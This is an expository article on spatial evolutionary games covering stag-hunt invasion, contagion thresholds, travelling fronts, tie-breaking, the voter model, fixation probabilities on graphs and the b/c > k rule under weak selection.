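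In any stag hunt, each strategy is the best response to itself, so an invader does well only if enough of its neighbours play the same strategy.

Cooperating pays more than defecting if the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours is above the tipping point of the well-mixed game, which in general is

a = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

Defecting has the higher payoff when the share of cooperating neighbours is below a, so defectors need a share of at least 1 − a. In Durrett's game, a is 1/2. A strategy that needs less than half of the neighbours is risk-dominant, a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. It is the better choice for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is risk-dominant if R + S is greater than T + P.

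The payoff-dominant strategy is the one that pays more when everyone plays it, and it need not be risk-dominant. If a defector gets 2.5 instead of 2 against a cooperator, *a* rises to 2/3 and defecting becomes risk-dominant. Cooperating is still payoff-dominant, because two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each.

### Best replies on the four-neighbour grid

Economists usually have players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them, as Sysi-Aho and colleagues did in the snowdrift game. On the four-neighbour grid, a player's best reply depends only on how many neighbours already play the invading strategy. A cell facing a flat border has one such neighbour, and a cell in a notch, the inner corner of a border, has two.

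| Share of neighbours the invader needs | Flat border | Notch | Small patch of invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | advances | fills | two adjacent cells spread everywhere |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | stays | fills | becomes a rectangle or disappears |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | stays | does not fill | loses its corners and disappears |
| Above 3/4 | retreats | does not fill | disappears |

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, proved the results in the first two rows for players who revise one at a time in random order. If one invading neighbour is enough to make a player switch, two adjacent invaders never switch back, because each has the other as a neighbour. Every cell next to them adopts the invading strategy when its turn comes. A single invader takes over the whole grid four times out of five, since it fails only if it revises before any of its four neighbours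 does.

If the invader needs two neighbours of its own kind, a two-by-two block survives because each of its cells touches two others. It cannot grow, because no cell outside touches more than one. A larger patch fills its notches until it is a rectangle, then stops growing. Two rectangles stay separate only if they are at least three steps apart, counting along rows and columns. If they are closer, a cell between them touches both and joins, and the new notches fill until one larger rectangle covers both.

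One extra invader on a flat side can move the whole side forward. The cells next to it in the new row now touch two invaders, one beside them and one behind, so they join, and then their neighbours do too, until the row reaches the corners. The extra invader touches only one other invader, so it may switch back before the row starts to fill. Away from the corners, three cells can change next, the extra invader and the two cells beside it, so the row starts to fill two times out of three.

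This differs from copy-the-best, under which a three-by-three block of cooperators could advance along its sides without such help.

In a random mixture, other invaders can supply the extra cells. A long side is more likely than a short one to have an invader nearby, so a large enough rectangle almost certainly keeps growing. An infinite grid contains such a rectangle somewhere, however rare the invaders are at the start. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2013) proves that invaders take over from a random start by comparing blocks of cells with bootstrap percolation, which works like the filling of notches. In one version, a cell becomes permanently occupied once it has an occupied neighbour in its row and another in its column. A 2016 paper with the same main title uses this comparison for players who copy their highest-scoring neighbour.

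On a finite grid, the rectangles may be too far apart. Suppose that invaders start at 5% of cells and need two invading neighbours. Most start alone and switch back. Two invaders that touch at a corner become a two-by-two block one time in six, because both cells between them must join before either invader leaves. With roughly one block per thousand cells, a 51 × 51 grid starts with two or three, which can easily stop growing.

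### Wider neighbourhoods

In a stag hunt, a player choosing a best reply adopts a strategy only if a large enough share of their neighbours use it. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked how large that required share can be while still letting the strategy spread from a finite patch to an infinite population. Morris calls the largest such share the contagion threshold.

| Layout | Neighbours | Contagion threshold |
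|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Cubic, three-dimensional | 6 | 1/6 |
| Square, four-neighbour | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square, eight-neighbour | 8 | 3/8 |
| Square, up to two cells away in each direction | 24 | 5/12 |
| Square, up to three cells away in each direction | 48 | 7/16 |

On the square grids, the threshold is the share of invaders among the neighbours of a cell that faces a flat border. If the neighbourhood extends n cells in each direction, this share is (2n + 1)/(4n + 4). It approaches 1/2 as n grows, because the cell's own row, which contains no invaders, makes up a smaller part of the neighbourhood.

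The threshold can never exceed 1/2, whatever the layout. If a player joins only when more than half of its neighbours are invaders, its joining reduces the number of links between invaders and everyone else. A finite patch starts with finitely many such links, so only finitely many players can join. Therefore, only a risk-dominant strategy can keep spreading from a finite patch by best replies alone.

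A wide neighbourhood also requires a larger patch. On the eight-neighbour grid, a strategy that needs three of the eight neighbours survives as a two-by-two block but does not grow. A two-by-three block grows because the cell next to the middle of its long side touches three invaders. Blume calculated that if players interact with everyone up to five cells away, and the invading strategy needs less than 42% of those neighbours to be playing it, a disc with a radius of 14 cells, or 636 players, is enough to take over. In a well-mixed population, the same strategy would need 42% of all players.

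Both strategies can coexist indefinitely between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. Morris proved this for all layouts in which the number of players within n steps grows more slowly than exponentially. The range is 1/4 to 3/4 on the four-neighbour grid and 3/8 to 5/8 on the eight-neighbour grid. The four-neighbour range matches the two rows of the table in which a flat border stays put.

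### Rare mistakes

If players sometimes choose the worse strategy by mistake, no arrangement is permanent. When mistakes are rare, the population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant strategy, whether it is well mixed or on a grid. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, pointed out that the time it takes to get there differs enormously between the two. In a large well-mixed population, the switch takes so long that play depends mostly on history.

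Ellison's argument is simplest on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. A risk-dominant strategy is a player's better choice if even one neighbour uses it, so it spreads around the whole ring from any adjacent pair. Suppose 100 players all defect, cooperating is the better choice once 40% of the others cooperate, and each player has a 1% chance per round of cooperating by mistake. On the ring, two adjacent players make this mistake together about once in 100 rounds. In a well-mixed population, 40 players must make it in the same round, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁵².

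Once a takeover has begun, though, it finishes more slowly when players interact locally. Blume showed that the time to finish then grows in proportion to the width of the grid, but only with the logarithm of the width when everyone meets everyone. This hardly affects the comparison of total times, because the wait for the first mistakes is so much longer. Convergence can also be fast when a strategy cannot spread from one patch. According to Morris, Peyton Young found that it is enough for every player to belong to a small, close-knit group, since each group can then switch by itself.

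On the four-neighbour grid, a mistake can start a flat border moving, but only in favour of the risk-dominant strategy. When a player just across the border adopts that strategy by mistake, the cells on either side of it along the border have two risk-dominant neighbours out of four. That is enough for them to switch to a strategy that needs less than half. A mistake in the other direction also gives the cells beside it two like neighbours, but the other strategy needs more than half, so the mistake does not spread.

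In an earlier paper, Blume proved a version of this result for mistakes that become less likely the more payoff they lose the player. The proof uses a potential, a quantity that changes by exactly a player's gain or loss whenever that player switches strategy. In the stag hunt, each pair of cooperating neighbours adds R − T to the potential, each pair of defecting neighbours adds P − S, and mixed pairs add nothing. The potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy, and as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in that state.

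With such mistakes, the critical patch, which is the smallest patch more likely to grow than to shrink, depends on the payoffs. In Durrett's game with T lowered to 1.5, a is 0.4. A defector facing a flat side of cooperators scores 4.5 and would score 3 by cooperating, so the mistake that starts a new row lowers its score by 1.5. A corner cooperator scores 6 and would score 5 by defecting, so that mistake lowers its score by 1. Removing a row of n cooperators takes n − 1 such mistakes one after another, because the last cooperator in the row switches without one. If mistakes are very rare, a square with n cells on a side grows if (n − 1) × 1 is greater than 1.5, so its side must be at least three cells.

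The same calculation for any a between 1/4 and 1/2 gives a critical side of 1/(2 − 4a) cells, whatever the other payoffs. At T = 1.9, where a is about 0.48, the side must be 11 cells long. As a approaches 1/2, the critical side grows without limit.

### Straight and curved fronts

A continuous model gives a similar result for smooth borders. It replaces the cells with a local share of cooperators, u, which varies from place to place and changes according to

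∂u/∂t = D∇²u + h·u(1 − u)(u − a),

where h = (R − T) + (P − S). The last term is the replicator equation for the stag hunt, and it is cubic in u. The term with D describes how strategies spread between neighbouring places, and makes the share at each point move towards the average around it. A later section deals with the theorem that yields an equation of this kind from a grid game with nearly equal payoffs.

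If cooperators fill the left half of the plane and defectors the right half, the border settles into a smooth front that keeps its shape as it moves. Durrett (2009), in *Coexistence in Stochastic Spatial Models*, finds the front's direction by multiplying its equation by its slope and integrating. The speed has the same sign as the integral of u(1 − u)(u − a) from 0 to 1, which is (1 − 2a)/12. Cooperators therefore advance if a is below one half.

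The speed itself follows from a shape that solves the equation exactly. If z is the distance from the middle of the front, the share of cooperators is u = 1/(1 + exp(z/L)), with a width L = √(2D/h). Substituting this into the equation gives the speed

c = (1 − 2a)√(hD/2).

Zhao (2016), in *Bistable Traveling Waves for Monotone Discrete-time Recursive Systems*, cites a proof by Paul Fife and Bryce McLeod that this front is the equation's only solution of its kind, apart from shifts in its position.

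The edge of a round patch of cooperators moves more slowly, because a place just outside it has more defectors around it than a place beside a straight border. If the radius ρ is large compared with L, the term with D contributes an extra −D/ρ to the speed in two dimensions, so the radius changes at the rate

dρ/dt = c − D/ρ.

The patch grows if its radius ρ is above the critical radius D/c, which equals L/(1 − 2a), and shrinks if it is below. The factor 1 − 2a also appears in the critical side length on the grid, for the same reason. The risk-dominant strategy's advantage must make up for the disadvantage of a curved or cornered edge, and that advantage falls to zero as a approaches one half.

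The table gives the results for Durrett's game and three changed values of T, with D = 1.

| T | a | Straight front | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | cooperators advance at 0.22 | 4.5 for cooperators |
| 1.9 | 0.48 | cooperators advance at 0.05 | 20 for cooperators |
| 2 | 0.50 | does not move | none |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | defectors advance at 0.29 | 3.5 for defectors |

At T = 2, neither side gains at a straight front, but a round patch of either strategy still shrinks. Its radius ρ falls at the rate 1/ρ, so a patch of radius 10 disappears after about 50 units of time and one of radius 20 after about 200. The small radii in the table are rough because the formula assumes a patch much larger than L, which is about 1.

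The critical radius in this equation does not come from chance, unlike the one in *Ecological invasion* (Allstadt, Caraco and Korniss, 2007). In that paper, two species compete for space, and small clusters of the invader can die out by chance even though it always reproduces faster than the resident. The critical radius there is the one at which a cluster is equally likely to grow or shrink. It follows a power law in the difference between the two species' reproduction rates, much as the radius here varies with 1 − 2a.

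The continuous model also predicts that a straight front stands still only at a = 1/2, whereas with best replies on the four-neighbour grid it stands still for any a between 1/4 and 3/4. The continuous model suits populations in which the share of cooperators varies smoothly over many cells. If strategies spread only weakly from cell to cell, a front can stop for a range of a, because the advancing strategy must take over an entire row before that row can help it spread to the next.

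### When the higher joint payoff wins

A player choosing a best reply compares the two strategies in the same place and against the same neighbours. Adding 10 to both R and T would greatly increase the payoff from mutual cooperation but would not change any player's choice, because a player gets the extra 10 from each cooperating neighbour whichever strategy it plays. The joint payoff therefore does not affect choices under best replies.

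A player that copies compares its score with those of neighbours in other positions, and a cooperating neighbour usually has more cooperators around it than a defector does. At T = 2.5, where defecting is risk-dominant, a defector at a straight border on the four-neighbour grid scores 5.5 and the cooperator facing it scores 9. Under copy-the-best, the defector switches to cooperating, even though a lone switch would have earned it only 3 in the current round. The rest of its row switches at the same time, so it scores 9 in the next round.

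For several rules, the cooperators' condition for winning, or for advancing along a straight border, has the form

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ depends on the rule and the layout. Risk dominance is the case σ = 1. Since R is greater than P, a larger σ gives more weight to the joint payoff. With T = 2.5, cooperators need σ above 1.25.

| Rule | σ | Advances at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies with rare mistakes | 1 | defectors |
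| Birth-death, nearly equal payoffs | 1 | defectors |
| Death-birth, nearly equal payoffs, six neighbours | 7/5 | cooperators |
| Copy-the-best, straight border, eight neighbours | 5/3 | cooperators |
| Copy-the-best, straight border, four neighbours | 3 | cooperators |

The two rows for nearly equal payoffs come from Durrett's 2014 paper, which proves these results for grids of three or more dimensions. With k neighbours, σ under death-birth updating is (k + 1)/(k − 1), so at T = 2.5 cooperators win if players have fewer than nine neighbours and lose if they have more than nine. In Durrett's original game, where a is exactly 1/2, cooperators win under death-birth updating for any number of neighbours.

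As in the prisoner's dilemma, a small patch of cooperators can fail under conditions where a straight border advances. Under copy-the-best on the four-neighbour grid, a two-by-two block of cooperators grows at T = 2.5, because its members score 6 and the defectors beside it score 5.5. If S falls to −1, cooperators along a straight border score 8 and still advance. Those in the block score only 4, less than the defectors' 5.5, so the block disappears in one round.

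The same split between rules appears on the ring, where *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that noisy best replies lead to the risk-dominant strategy, while some forms of imitation favour the payoff-dominant one. On other networks, the outcome depends on further details of the rule.

People on a ring behaved more like players who choose best replies. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly played a three-player game. Fixed groups of three quickly settled on the payoff-dominant outcome, whereas participants who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A fixed group has no outsiders from whom the risk-dominant choice could spread. The result fits Ellison's argument, though it does not show which rule the participants followed.

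### More than two strategies

In a well-mixed stag hunt, the winner depends on the starting share of cooperators. On a large grid, a random start contains patches of every size, so if the fronts between strategies can move, their direction matters much more than the starting share. Rick Durrett and Simon Levin proposed a general form of this idea in *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)* (1994). When the well-mixed equations have two stable states, they expected only the state that advances where the two meet to win in space. It would first establish itself in some region, which would then grow at a constant speed.

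They also warned against simply adding a diffusion term to the well-mixed equations, because the equation that correctly describes a grid can behave differently. Under death-birth updating at T = 2.5, for example, the ordinary replicator equation with diffusion predicts that defectors advance, but the correct equation for six neighbours predicts the opposite.

Much of the 1994 picture rested on simulations, as Durrett acknowledges in *Stochastic Spatial Models* (1999). Mathematicians have proved parts of it for "fast stirring", in which neighbouring cells also swap their contents very often. In one model that Durrett analysed with Claudia Neuhauser, occupied cells empty at rate 1. Each empty cell picks two random neighbours at rate β and becomes occupied if both are occupied. In the well-mixed version, the population can persist if β is above 4. On the grid, the threshold approaches 4.5 as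 stirring gets faster. At that value, the stable shares of occupied cells are 0 and 2/3, and the unstable share is 1/3, halfway between them, as in a stag hunt with a = 1/2. For β between 4 and 4.5, empty space advances into occupied space.

The proof is harder when more than one share changes. Durrett and Glen Swindle completed one for a model of a car's catalytic converter, in which each surface site is empty or holds carbon monoxide or oxygen, using earlier work that had established that the travelling front exists. Durrett's 2009 review also describes a simulated contest between two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one of which makes a toxin that kills the other. In the well-mixed equations, the toxin producers cannot invade when rare, because they reproduce more slowly. On a 200 × 200 grid, the toxin producers started rare, separated into their own regions and eliminated the other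 strain by time 1,000.

For games with two strategies and nearly equal payoffs, Durrett's 2014 paper proves the rule completely on grids of three or more dimensions. If both strategies are stable in the equation for the grid, cooperators take over when the share of cooperators at the unstable equilibrium is below one half, and defectors take over when it is above. For games with three strategies, Durrett called the case of two stable states perhaps the most important open problem. The theory available then did not guarantee that a front between the two states exists, or that other starting arrangements settle into one.

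Blume's proof for best replies allows any number of strategies but covers only certain games. In the simplest of these, players get nothing unless they match, and each strategy has its own payoff for a match. The strategy with the highest payoff then takes over from a large enough patch if neighbourhoods are wide enough. Suppose the payoffs for matching are 5, 4 and 1. A player is certain to prefer the first strategy once more than 4/9 of its neighbours play it, even if all the others play the second. On the eight-neighbour grid, 4/9 is too high for a flat border to advance, since Morris's formula gives a limit of 3/8. The border advances if players interact with everyone up to four cells away in each direction, because the limit is then 9/20, just above 4/9.

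## Two strategies with equal fitness: drift, frozen borders and takeover by chance

In the continuous model of the stag hunt, a straight front stands still at a = 1/2 because neither strategy has an advantage. Two strategies on a grid can also earn exactly the same payoff, either everywhere or only where they meet. The outcome then depends on how the copying rule treats a tie.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector facing each other across a border have the same score. The border freezes under copy-the-best and under the rule that Fu and colleagues used, because neither rule lets a player copy a neighbour with the same score. Under the Fermi rule, a difference of zero gives a copying probability of one half, so players on both sides sometimes switch strategies and the border wanders. Birth-death and death-birth updating also leave the outcome to chance. Durrett notes that without selection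 both reduce to the voter model, in which scores have no effect.

Breaking ties by chance can still give one strategy an advantage. The table shows what happens at first to a lone cooperator on the four-neighbour grid when all cells have the same score and each cell updates once per time step on average.

| What a player does on a tie | Cooperators gained per step | Cooperators lost per step |
|---|---|---|
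| Keeps its own strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Copies a random neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Copies a random neighbour half the time (Fermi rule) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin between the strategies it sees, its own included | 2 | 1/2 |
| Takes the most common strategy among its neighbours | 0 | 1 |

When players toss a coin between the two strategies, a lone cooperator has an advantage because it is rare. Each of its four neighbours sees one cooperator and several defectors, yet gives both strategies the same chance. When players follow the majority, the lone cooperator disappears because it is outnumbered. It is as likely to spread as to disappear only when players copy a random neighbour, at full or half speed.

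### Standoffs

In the game with a benefit b and a cost c, a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours out of k scores ib − kc, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours scores jb. The scores are equal if the cost ratio is

r = (i − j)/k.

Laird, Goyal and Yazdani (2013) used this condition to study what they call standoffs, in which a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same score. If this is true of every such pair on the grid and players copy only higher scorers, the grid never changes.

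Cooperators and defectors can tie at only a few values of r. On the four-neighbour grid, a cooperator at a border has at most three cooperating neighbours and a defector there has at least one, so a tie requires r = 1/4 or r = 1/2. On the eight-neighbour grid, a cooperator at a straight border has i = 5 cooperating neighbours and a defector has j = 3, so they tie at r = 1/4, the value at which cooperators stop advancing under copy-the-best. In the snowdrift game, the two have equal fitness when v = (k − j)/(k + j − i), which is 5/6 for the same straight border.

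Ties may be more common in practice than the condition suggests, because people setting up simulations are quite likely to choose round values of r such as 0.25 or 0.5. Even when r allows ties, most configurations are not standoffs. Laird and colleagues searched about 8 million cases on small grids and found 1,709 standoffs, roughly one in 4,700.

Some of these patterns repeat across the grid and others do not. Laird and colleagues argue that only the non-repeating ones are likely to arise unaided. One repeating pattern, on the four-neighbour grid at r = 1/2, is a standoff between alternating stripes of cooperators and defectors, each two cells wide. To arise from a disordered start, the stripes would have to be perfectly straight across the whole grid, and one misplaced cell is enough to start the pattern changing.

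At r = 1/4, a lone two-by-two block of cooperators and the surrounding defectors are evenly matched. With b = 4 and c = 1, each cooperator scores 4, and so does each defector beside the block. The same is true of several blocks placed anywhere on the grid, whether or not they line up, as long as no defector touches two of them.

A standoff lasts only while players keep their strategies when scores are tied. If one defector beside the two-by-two block becomes a cooperator by mistake, it scores only 0. The block cooperator next to it now scores 8, so the one defector still touching that block cooperator may copy it. The defector that touches both the new cooperator and the block also scores 8, twice as much as the block cooperator beside it, so that cooperator may become a defector.

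### Ties broken in a fixed order

Even if players keep their own strategy on a tie, some ties remain unresolved. At T = 8/5 in the T-only game, for example, a player's two best neighbours can be a cooperator and a defector with equal scores. A simple program may copy whichever neighbour comes first in its list, which favours one direction on the grid.

*Territorial Conflict as a Cellular Automaton* (Arias Noguerales, 2026) simulates a different kind of contest, using a model derived from the board game *Risk*. Each cell has an owner and a number of troops, and it attacks its weakest hostile neighbour if it is stronger than that neighbour by a set margin. All cells act at once. Ties arise when a cell's two weakest hostile neighbours are equally strong or when two equally strong cells attack the same target.

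Arias Noguerales ran the model 640 times on a 32 × 32 grid with joined edges, breaking ties with a list of priorities drawn at random for each run and kept throughout it. Repeating the runs with ties broken by cell number gave nearly the same number that ended with a single owner, 172 compared with 169 for random priorities. The two versions differed in the runs that ended in a repeating cycle of more than 32 steps.

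When ties were broken by cell number, 58 of the 59 long cycles had lengths that were multiples of 32, the width of the grid, because patterns were travelling around it. With random priorities, only about 6% of the long cycles had such lengths. Most of the 111 cycles consisted of small groups of cells that changed back and forth in place, each group with its own period. The tie-breaking order therefore produced the travelling patterns.

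The same problem could affect any spatial game with ties, although this model has no cooperators or defectors. Changing the payoff slightly or breaking ties at random would show whether a moving pattern depends on the order of the cells.

### The voter model

Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced the voter model in 1973 to describe spatial conflict. *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (Holley and Liggett, 1975) introduced it independently. Each cell is a voter who occasionally adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. In a game, the model describes two strategies with equal fitness, such as two cooperative strategies that behave identically once no defectors are left, or two equally fit strains at the edge of a microbial colony.

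The chance that a cell switches when it updates is the share of its neighbours that play the other strategy. Two neighbouring cells with different strategies are therefore equally likely to copy each other. *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension* (Dornic, Chaté and colleagues, 2001) describes this in terms of pairs, with a mixed pair equally likely to become two of one kind or two of the other. This holds for every mixed pair, whatever surrounds it. The average number of cooperators over many runs therefore stays constant, although the number in any single run goes up and down.

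The fixation probability follows from this. Cox (1989), in *Coalescing Random Walks and Voter Model Consensus Times on the Torus*, states that on a finite grid with joined edges, the voter model is certain to end with all cells alike. Suppose the grid has N cells, of which n start as cooperators. A run ends with either N cooperators or none, and the average over all runs must still be n. If p is the probability that cooperators take every cell, then pN = n, so

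p = n/N.

A strategy's fixation probability equals its starting share of the population. *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model* (Tartaglia, Cugliandolo and Picco, 2015) gives the same derivation in terms of magnetism, with the two opinions written as +1 and −1.

When the two strategies have equal fitness, nine cooperators on a 51 × 51 grid take over with a probability of 9/2601, or about 0.35%, whether they start as a three-by-three block, in a row or scattered. But under copy-the-best at T = 1.55, the block grows and the other two arrangements disappear after one round. With equal fitness, a single newcomer on a grid of N cells takes over with a probability of 1/N, which researchers use as a benchmark when payoffs differ slightly.

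### Tracing ancestors backwards

Another way to derive the same result is to trace a cell's strategy back in time. The cell copied it from a random neighbour, which had copied it from a random neighbour of its own, and so on back to the start, so the trail is a random walk. The walks of two cells are independent until they reach the same cell at the same moment. From there back the two cells have the same ancestors, so their walks stay merged.

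Holley and Liggett proved this correspondence, known as duality, and used it to work out the long-run behaviour of the voter model. On a finite grid, all the walks eventually merge into one, so every cell's strategy comes from the same starting cell. If the grid's edges are joined, all positions are alike, so each of the N cells is equally likely to be that starting cell. The chance that cooperators take over is therefore their starting share of the grid.

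If the grid's edges are not joined, a cell's chance of being the common ancestor depends on its position. When a cell dies and a random neighbour fills the gap, that chance is proportional to the cell's number of neighbours, so a corner cell on the four-neighbour grid has half the chance of a cell in the middle. When a random cell instead reproduces and replaces a neighbour, the chance is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, and a corner cell has twice the chance of one in the middle. Two rules that are identical on a grid with joined edges can thus differ on a grid without them.

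The walks also show how a border changes over time. Suppose cooperators fill one half of a very large grid and defectors the other. After t time steps, a cell is a cooperator if its walk leads back to the cooperators' half. On the four-neighbour grid, the walk's net movement perpendicular to the border has a standard deviation of √(t/2) cells. After 200 steps this is 10 cells, so a cell ten rows inside the cooperators' half has about a 16% chance of being a defector. A cell ten rows inside the defectors' half has the same chance of being a cooperator, so the border grows more ragged but its average position doesn't move.

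A large round patch changes in the same way. Dornic and colleagues found that its edge roughens until the ragged zone is about as wide as the patch's original radius, and the patch slowly breaks up. A round patch shrinks steadily in the continuous stag hunt at a = 1/2, but not here, because the voter model has no equivalent of surface tension. A curved edge gives neither side an advantage, since every mixed pair is equally likely to change either way.

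### One, two and three dimensions

Two neighbouring cells must have the same strategy once their walks have merged. On an endless line or square grid, any two walks are certain to merge eventually, but on an endless cubic grid, the walks of two neighbouring cells merge with a probability of only about 34%.

| Layout | Walks of two neighbouring cells | Endless grid | Takeover time on N cells grows like |
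|---|---|---|---|
| Line or ring | certain to meet | patches grow without limit | N² |
| Square | certain to meet, but slowly | patches grow without limit | N ln N |
| Cubic | meet about 34% of the time | a lasting mixture | N |

On an endless cubic grid that starts half-and-half, neighbours end up alike about 67% of the time, because those that share an ancestor are alike and the rest still have a 50% chance of being alike. The mixture then persists. A finite cubic grid eventually becomes uniform, but according to Tartaglia and colleagues, this takes a large random fluctuation in the whole population.

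On the square grid, patches grow very slowly. The share of neighbouring pairs with different strategies falls in proportion to 1/ln t, so it only halves between a thousand steps and a million. If borders were under surface tension, the share would fall in proportion to 1/√t and shrink about thirtyfold over the same period. Patches of all sizes up to about √t cells across coexist.

Tartaglia and colleagues found that a finite square grid passes through two stages. At the start, the grid is a random half-and-half mixture, and neither strategy has a connected cluster that spans it, because that requires a strategy to fill a fraction 0.593 of the cells. In the first stage, the clusters come to resemble those of a random mixture exactly at that threshold, including one that spans the grid. In the second, which comes much later, one strategy takes every cell.

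On a 100 × 100 grid that starts half-and-half, one strategy takes over completely after roughly 20,000 time steps on average, compared with about 7,000 in a well-mixed population of the same size. A simulation of a few thousand time steps could therefore end with both equally fit strategies still present, giving the false impression that something maintains them both.

Equal fitness doesn't always end in takeover, though. If players follow the majority of their neighbours, borders do have surface tension and patches grow faster. But some runs on the square grid freeze as straight stripes, according to earlier results cited by Arias Noguerales. Each cell at a stripe's edge has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other, so the majority rule leaves it unchanged.

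The slow growth of patches in the voter model does not depend on its exact rule. Dornic and colleagues simulated many variants in which the speed of change depends on the cells around a mixed pair, and patches grew in the same way as long as each pair was equally likely to turn either way. They also found that rules that favour neither strategy overall, but do not keep the odds equal for every pair, behave like the voter model at the transition between order and lasting disorder. If the strategies play different roles, the transition generally behaves like directed percolation instead, which fits the way cooperators disappear near their extinction threshold.

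### A fixed fitness advantage

The starting arrangement can be irrelevant even when one strategy is fitter. Suppose a newcomer reproduces at f times the rate of everyone else, wherever it is and whoever its neighbours are. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs*, asked how likely such a newcomer is to take over a network under birth-death updating. In a well-mixed population of N players, the probability is

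(1 − 1/f)/(1 − 1/f^N).

At f = 1.1 in a large population, this is about 9%, so a 10% advantage still fails ten times out of eleven.

Lieberman and colleagues define a cell's temperature as the rate at which its neighbours' offspring replace its occupant. Their isothermal theorem states that a network has the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population, for every f, exactly when all its cells have the same temperature. On the four-neighbour grid with joined edges, a cell receives a quarter of the offspring of each of its four neighbours, so every temperature is 1. On a grid without joined edges, a corner cell receives a third of the offspring of each of its two neighbours, so its temperature is 2/3 and the grid does not meet the theorem's condition.

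The proof again uses the links between newcomers and residents, as EvoLudo's *Moran graphs* explains. The number of newcomers changes only when the cell at one end of such a link replaces the cell at the other. On each link, the newcomer replaces the resident at a rate proportional to f, and the resident replaces the newcomer at a rate proportional to 1. The next change therefore adds a newcomer with probability f/(1 + f), whatever the number, size or shape of the patches.

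The number of newcomers therefore moves up or down by one with fixed odds, and its chance of reaching N from a start of n is

(1 − 1/f^n)/(1 − 1/f^N).

As f approaches 1, this becomes n/N, the result for the voter model. At f = 1.1, nine newcomers have about a 58% chance of taking over a large grid, whether they start as a block, a row or scattered cells.

The arrangement does affect how long the takeover takes. On the four-neighbour grid, a three-by-three block has 12 mixed links, a row of nine has 20, and nine scattered cells have 36. Changes therefore come three times as fast at first for the scattered cells as for the block, though the odds that a change is a gain are the same. In EvoLudo's simulations, takeover is fastest when everyone is connected to everyone, much slower on a ring, and in between on a square grid.

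On networks whose cells have different temperatures, a newcomer's chance of taking over depends on where it starts. In one example from Lieberman and colleagues, the players stand in a line and each player's offspring always replaces the player to its right. Only a newcomer at the left end can take over, so a newcomer placed at random has a fixation probability of 1/N, whatever its fitness f. In a large star, where one central player is linked to all the others, a newcomer with fitness f is as likely to take over as one with fitness f² on a network with equal temperatures. At f = 1.1, this raises the probability from 9% to 17%.

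The theorem is also limited to birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, the probability that a patch's next change is a gain depends slightly on its shape. At f = 1.1 on the four-neighbour grid, this probability is 51.8% for a lone newcomer and 53.0% for a two-by-two block. Under birth-death updating, it is 52.4% for both.

### When fitness depends on the neighbours

In a game, a strategy's fitness varies from place to place, so mixed links no longer all have the same odds. With b = 3, c = 1, birth-death updating, and fitness equal to 1 + 0.1 × payoff, nine cooperators among defectors on the four-neighbour grid have the following chances that the next change is a gain.

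| Arrangement of nine cooperators | Fitness of cooperators at the border | Fitness of adjacent defectors | Next change is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three block | 1.2 or 1.5 | 1.3 | 50% |
| Single row | 0.9 or 1.2 | 1.3 | 46% |
| Scattered, no defector touching two | 0.6 | 1.3 | 32% |

The defectors beside the patch have the same fitness in all three arrangements, because each touches one cooperator. The cooperators' fitness varies with the number of cooperators next to them. With a fixed advantage, the rows of the table would be identical, so the differences arise only because payoffs depend on neighbours.

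Patches of the same shape can have different outcomes. Lieberman and colleagues consider players on a ring, each of whom puts its offspring in the next cell clockwise and plays with one neighbour. Cooperators starting from a single cell always form one unbroken stretch. It grows when the cooperator at the front, its clockwise end, replaces the defector ahead, and shrinks when the defector behind the stretch replaces the rearmost cooperator. Whether selection favours the cooperators depends on the payoffs of the front cooperator and the defector behind the stretch.

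If everyone plays the neighbour ahead, the cooperator at the front faces a defector and earns S, while the defector at the back faces a cooperator and earns T. Cooperators have the advantage only if S > T, which is never true in the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone plays the neighbour behind, the cooperator at the front earns R from another cooperator and the defector at the back earns P from another defector. Cooperators then have the advantage whenever R > P, which is true in every prisoner's dilemma.

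Lieberman and colleagues also let the two strategies play neighbours in opposite directions. If cooperators play the neighbour behind and defectors the neighbour ahead, the condition becomes R > T, as in the stag hunt. If the directions are reversed, it becomes S > P, as in the snowdrift game. All four versions have the same ring and the same temperatures, and would give identical results if the fitness advantage were fixed.

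Lieberman and colleagues proved that, for networks in general, deciding whether a population is open to invasion is NP-hard when fitness depends on the neighbours. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve a large class of problems with no known fast solution. On regular grids, the calculation is manageable when payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, because the process then stays close to the voter model.

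## Almost equal strategies: when benefit over cost must exceed the number of neighbours

When two strategies have equal fitness, n cooperators on a grid of N cells take over with probability n/N, whatever their arrangement. Under weak selection, fitness is 1 + w × payoff with w close to zero, so payoffs make cooperators slightly more or less likely to gain a cell next than to lose one. The grid still passes through almost the same configurations as under pure drift (the voter model), and for about as long. The takeover probability is therefore approximately n/N plus w times the payoff bias summed over the course of the voter model. Selection favours cooperators if this sum is positive.

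### Two rivals for an empty cell

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperators under death-birth updating if

b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours. The cost ratio r must therefore be below 1/4 on the four-neighbour grid and below 1/8 on the eight-neighbour grid.

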